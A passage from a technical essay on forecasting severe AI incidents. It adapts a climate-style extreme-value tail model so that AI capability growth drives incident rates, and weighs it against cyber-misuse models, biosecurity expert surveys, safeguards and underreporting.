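A test stops separating AI models once they pass nearly all of it, whereas a thermometer works as well at 3 degrees of warming as at 1. In 2025 Ho and colleagues placed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the hardest benchmarks in their data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives that model a score of 98 percent on the benchmark's second version. Researchers then have to build a harder test and link its scores to the old ones, which is difficult when companies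 have withdrawn the older models. Such withdrawals were one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026. A tail model fitted to one version of an index may have to be refitted whenever the version changes, using past values that nobody can measure any more.

Finally, policy can affect AI capability much sooner than global temperature. The choice of emissions scenario takes decades to change global temperature noticeably, so it matters little to a forecast for the next decade. A decision to stop training larger models could affect capability within months, and forecasts can help lead to such a decision. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one, the forecast would turn out wrong even if it had correctly predicted what would have happened without the pause.

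## A tail model of AI incidents driven by a capability forecast

Two years ahead, the slower and faster trends in AI time horizons differ by about 3.2 doublings. The effect of that gap on a forecast of severe incidents depends on how strongly incidents respond to capability and how heavy the tail of their losses is. An analyst can compare these three factors by adapting the engineer's flood model, replacing temperature with capability and river flow with losses.

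### The model

Suppose the analyst records every AI incident that causes more than a fixed amount of damage, say 1 million dollars. Let $x$ be capability, counted in doublings of the time horizon from today, so that $x$ is 0 now and 1 when the horizon has doubled. Both the yearly number of incidents, $\lambda$, and the scale of the generalized Pareto distribution for their losses, $\sigma$, grow with $x$:

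$$\lambda(x) = \lambda_0\, 2^{ax}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sigma_0\, 2^{bx}$$

If $a$ is 0.2, five doublings of the time horizon double the number of incidents. If $b$ is 0.2, they double the scale of the losses. The shape $\xi$ stays constant, as in most of the climate models.

The yearly rate of incidents whose losses go more than $s$ beyond the threshold is the number of incidents times the probability that one is that large:

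$$R(s,x) = \lambda_0\, 2^{ax}\left[1 + \frac{\xi s}{\sigma_0\, 2^{bx}}\right]^{-1/\xi}$$

For very large losses, the 1 in the bracket is negligible. Without it, the powers of 2 come out of the bracket and combine:

$$R(s,x) \approx R(s,0)\; 2^{kx}, \qquad k = a + \frac{b}{\xi}$$

Each doubling of the time horizon therefore multiplies the rate of the largest incidents by $2^k$, but the total number of incidents by only $2^a$. With $a$ and $b$ both 0.2 and a shape parameter of 0.8, $k$ is 0.45, so five doublings make incidents twice as common overall and the largest ones nearly five times as common. An analyst who tracked only the total would underestimate the growth in the worst cases.

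The formula divides $b$ by the shape because the heavier the tail, the more slowly it thins out, so making every loss somewhat larger adds proportionally fewer incidents above any high level. The formula needs a positive shape. If the shape is zero or negative, there is no single $k$, and the growth is steeper at higher loss levels.

An analyst cannot tell from very large incidents alone whether capability is making incidents more frequent or more damaging, because both effects enter through $k$. To forecast the far tail, they need only $k$ and today's rate.

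### What existing AI risk models contain

Fitting this model requires a record of incidents that gives the loss from each and the capability of AI at the time. None of the following studies fits a loss tail to such a record with capability as the covariate, and none weights its incident counts by severity. Several supply something that resembles one part of the model.

An analyst can borrow data from other industries to help model the tail. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts from a similar process without AI, such as the time that conventional warehouse machinery takes to pick goods. With a small probability, the outcome comes instead from a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter, which represents extreme failures by the AI. The analyst sets that probability and the shape parameter by judgement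 and revises them as data arrive. The borrowed data describe ordinary outcomes, while the far tail depends almost entirely on the analyst's judgement. The model also treats AI as either present or absent, with no scale of capability.

The most developed link between capability and harm comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack. For each type, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one type, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI solved harder tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The estimates for the other eight types came from a language model simulating experts.

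The benchmark result in these models can be a single value or a probability distribution, so an analyst could enter a capability forecast directly. Murray and colleagues ran the models at two fixed capability levels: the best AI of October 2025 and an AI that solves every task they used. Expected losses were higher with the 2025 AI than without AI for seven of the nine types, and higher still with the stronger AI.

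The human experts' distribution of total risk also became heavier-tailed as capability rose. But that distribution describes their uncertainty about the average yearly loss, whereas $\xi$ describes how single incidents vary in size. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail, and say that modelling the tail separately would probably give better estimates than relying on experts to account for it when they estimate an average.

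Some of the inputs may also be correlated. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified. If $a$ and $b$ in the tail model each have a standard error of 0.1 and the shape is 0.8, the standard error of $k$ is 0.16 when the two errors are independent and 0.23 when they are perfectly correlated, as they might be if the same experts were too pessimistic about both.

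Insurers have some evidence on frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report co-written by several insurers, describes an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. An index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. The time horizon measured on METR's January 2026 tasks has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023. Incidents therefore doubled about once for every 2.8 doublings of the horizon, which gives a rough value of 0.36 for $a$.

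Growth in use adds about 0.78 to this figure, and the falling rate per unit of use subtracts about 0.42. If use levelled off while AI kept getting more reliable, $a$ would turn negative, so even a good estimate from these years might not hold for the next few. Trout and colleagues also warn that the data are noisy, cover a short period and mix very different kinds of incident.

They see signs that the severity tail is thickening. Their examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a solar company's 2025 lawsuit over false claims in Google's AI search, which involves tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. But the worst loss on record tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. With a shape of 0.8, four times as many incidents make the largest one about three times as large. A handful of court cases is too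 little data to tell whether $b$ is above zero, let alone whether the shape has changed.

Trout and colleagues argue more convincingly that one flaw could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, because three companies supply the underlying AI for over 80 percent of deployments. The tail model would have to count all those losses as one incident, and a record of separate losses at single businesses is little help in estimating how large such an incident could be.

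Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested a method that fits a tail to the behaviour of an individual AI model. It scores how close each test prompt brings the model to failure, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to the much larger number of prompts in real use. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. They show that such a forecast can be far too low when real use contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks. A loss tail fitted to chatbot errors and fraud could be too low for the same reason if the worst future incidents are of another kind, such as an engineered epidemic.

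### Asking experts for the link

Experts can directly estimate how the probability of an event as rare as a human-caused epidemic depends on AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various capabilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent without conditions and 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems with laboratory experiments.

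Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The conditional estimate was more useful than a single forecast would have been, because a reader could replace 0.3 percent with 1.5 percent as soon as the test result came in. Flood tables that give results by level of warming are useful for the same reason.

A later survey, however, casts doubt on the fivefold increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 forecasters and experts answered a very similar question about 2028 some months after o3's result, and their median was still 0.3 percent. They were not the same group, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that experts may raise their estimates less when a capability arrives than they had said they would.

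One possible reason is that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Parry and colleagues' survey accompanied a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with access to AI, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Respondents' median forecast for the AI group had been 27 percent. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their median estimate was 0.7 percent for a scenario in which a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

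The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and because it used AI models from mid-2025. But it shows how much the link can depend on the choice of covariate. AI had passed the written test but had no measurable effect in the laboratory, so a model that linked risk to written test scores would have predicted a large rise in risk, while one that linked it to laboratory results would have predicted no rise.

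The respondents disagreed far more about the level of risk than about the effect of capability. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The two surveys linked greater capability to changes of about twofold to fivefold in the median estimate, though individual respondents may have differed more.

### A worked calculation

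The figures in this example are illustrative. Nobody has estimated them from incident data. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year above the threshold today, and the analyst wants the rate of incidents that exceed it by more than 1,000 times today's scale. With $a$ and $b$ both 0.2, the full formula gives these results for three values of the shape:

| Shape | Yearly rate today | Yearly rate after five doublings | Increase |
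|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0023 (1 in 430 years) | 0.015 | 6.3-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.023 (1 in 43 years) | 0.11 | 4.7-fold |
| 1.0 | 0.10 (1 in 10 years) | 0.40 | 4.0-fold |

Moving the shape from 0.6 to 1.0 raises today's rate 43-fold but changes the increase by a factor of only 1.6. The reason is that today's rate contains the term $(\xi s/\sigma_0)^{-1/\xi}$, which is extremely sensitive to the shape when $s$ is large. The same term appears in the future rate, so it cancels when the analyst divides one by the other. All that remains of the shape is its effect on $k$ through $b/\xi$. (The table gives rates because the expected loss is infinite when the shape is 1.)

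The cancellation works well here because $b$ is small. If capability mainly made incidents larger, the shape would matter for the increase too. With $b$ at 1, the factor by which five doublings multiply the rate would be about ten times as large at a shape of 0.6 as at a shape of 1.0.

The next table shows the factor by which the rate changes when one input (the capability forecast, the link or the shape) moves across its range. The capability forecast ranges from 3.4 doublings in two years on the slower trend to 6.7 on the faster one. In the first column, the link is weak and poorly known, with a $k$ of 0.45 that could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. In the second, it is strong and well known, with a $k$ between 1.4 and 1.6.

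| Input that varies | $k = 0.45 \pm 0.25$ | $k = 1.5 \pm 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, from the slower trend to the faster | 2.7 | 29 |
| Link, after five doublings | 5.7 | 2 |
| Shape, from 0.6 to 1.0, for today's rate | 43 | 43 |

With the weak link, the capability forecast matters least. An analyst who knew the 2028 time horizon exactly would still be uncertain about the increase by a factor of nearly six. With the strong link, the capability forecast matters far more than the link. The rule that compares relative uncertainties gives the same answer, because the two capability forecasts differ by about 65 percent of their average, while the range of $k$ is 111 percent of its central value with the weak link and 13 percent with the strong one.

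Even with the strong link, the shape has the largest effect on the level of risk. The capability forecast has the largest effect only on the increase in risk, and only if $b$ is small or the shape is well known. For example, if $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.8 and the shape is 0.8, then $k$ is 1.5. With the same $a$ and $b$, a shape of 0.6 would make $k$ 1.8 and a shape of 1.0 would make it 1.3, a much wider range than 0.1 either way. The strong and precise link is most plausible if capability mainly affects the number of incidents.

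The strength of the link also determines whether the analyst can safely use a central capability forecast. If the slower and faster trends are equally likely and $k$ is 0.45, the average of the two rates is 13 percent higher than the rate calculated from the average capability. When $k$ is 1.5, the average is 2.8 times that rate, because nearly all of it comes from the faster trend.

Both columns start from today's rate, which suits a link that experts have estimated relative to today. If the analyst instead fitted the link to past incidents, an error in $k$ would accumulate from the middle of that record, several doublings ago, and would have a larger effect.

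With complete reporting over seven doublings, such a fit would need about ten very large incidents to estimate a $k$ of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.25. Estimating a $k$ of 1.5 to within 0.1 would take more than 200, partly because steep growth puts most of the incidents in the last doubling or two. The second column therefore can't be estimated from incident data for now and would have to come from theory or experiments.

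### Sudden jumps

The model assumes that risk grows smoothly, but an AI might be unable to carry out some attack until it can do every step. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies a simple version in which the loss is zero while some property of an AI system, such as the computing power behind it, stays below a critical value, and jumps once the property passes it. The chance of a very large loss is then essentially the chance of crossing that value. Perrier does not estimate where any such value lies, and a $k$ fitted to incidents from below it would not predict the jump.

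Deepfake incidents may already have undergone something like a jump. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts monthly counts of deepfake incidents for media attention and software availability. The adjusted series shifts upward in March 2022, which the paper links to the release of better tools, and stays high for the remaining 43 months. The adjustment is rough because it measures availability by how many GitHub users had bookmarked the software, but the shift remained after changes to the adjustment's main settings.

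An analyst can allow for a jump by giving it a probability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a threshold lies within the next ten doublings, with every position equally likely, and that crossing it would multiply the rate by 100. On the slower trend, the chance of crossing it within two years is 3.4 percent, which raises the average rate 4.4-fold. On the faster trend, the chance is 6.7 percent and the average rate rises 7.6-fold. With $k$ at 0.45, the ratio between the rates under the two capability forecasts then grows from 2.7 to nearly 5.

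A possible threshold is therefore a reason to care more about the capability forecast. It also makes the answer depend heavily on the 10 percent and the 100, which are guesses made without data. The smooth model is a reasonable guide to the kinds of incidents that already happen, but for new kinds the analyst can do little except state such guesses openly.

### Safeguards that change the link

Safeguards can lower the risk at a given capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the AI and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. If $k$ were 0.45, a reduction of that size would offset 3.7 doublings of capability, more than the gap between the slower and faster trends.

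If a safeguard always blocks the same share of incidents, it lowers the level of risk but does not change $k$. If safeguards weaken as AI improves, $k$ rises. For example, if they stop 90 percent of attempted misuse today and 50 percent after five doublings, the share that gets through rises fivefold, which adds 0.46 to $k$ and doubles it. If safeguards instead improved during the years of the record, the fitted $k$ is too low for a future in which they stop improving.

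As a remedy, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. They left this factor out because attackers could still get round the safeguards on leading models in 2025. They also left out improvements in defence, arguing that attackers tend to adopt new technology faster than defenders. Adding these factors would separate capability from protection, but each is another covariate to forecast, and both depend on decisions by companies and governments.

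Incidents can lead to new safeguards. Abraham and colleagues note that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, and that reported self-driving incidents have tended to fall back within a year of a major accident. Deepfake incidents did not fall back, which they attribute to anonymous users running the software beyond the reach of regulators. A constant $k$ is therefore more plausible for freely available software than for services that a few companies can switch off.

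### Incidents that nobody reports

Missing reports do limited harm if the share of large incidents recorded is constant. If it is always one in five, the estimated rate is five times too low at every level of capability, but $k$ is unaffected. But if the share recorded rises from 10 to 40 percent over five doublings as the public becomes more interested in AI, recorded incidents increase fourfold even if the true rate is constant. This adds 0.4 to the estimate of $k$, nearly as much as its assumed true value of 0.45.

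Abraham and colleagues could check how well press reports track real events, because California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of incidents in a database built from media reports had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of collisions reported to the state. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions.

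Most of those collisions were probably minor, and the press is less likely to miss a disaster, so large incidents should give a more reliable $k$ than small ones. Selective reporting would still distort the shape, because a record that misses the smaller losses makes the tail look heavier than it is. A threshold high enough that nearly every incident above it becomes public would reduce both problems but leave very few incidents to fit.

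Even a well-reported misuse incident may lack the information the analyst needs. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. They also expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find, which would remove the baseline for measuring AI's effect. Compulsory reporting of AI use and the size of the loss would help more than a larger collection of press stories.

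### False precision

A formula with a $k$ of 0.45 can make guesses look like measurements. Murray and colleagues report that, for the one type of attack that both groups assessed, human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in places more than ten times those of the simulated experts. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but defend publishing them because specific figures let experts find out where they disagree.

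This defence is reasonable within limits, but some uses of a risk model need the level itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not a measure of risk. They outline a system in which developers estimate the risk and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. If the limit for the incidents in the worked example were one in 100 years, no improvement in the capability forecast would settle whether today's AI meets it, because the estimated rate is one in 430 years with a shape of 0.6 and one in 10 years with a shape of 1.0.

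A regulator could instead ask how much more dangerous the next generation of AI would be. One more doubling of the time horizon raises the rate of the largest incidents by 37 percent if $k$ is 0.45, and by 15 to 62 percent as $k$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. The estimate is still uncertain, but its range is narrow enough to compare with the expected effect of a safeguard. If an analyst publishes the increase for each level of capability, along with the range for $k$, readers can also apply their own forecasts of when AI will reach each level.
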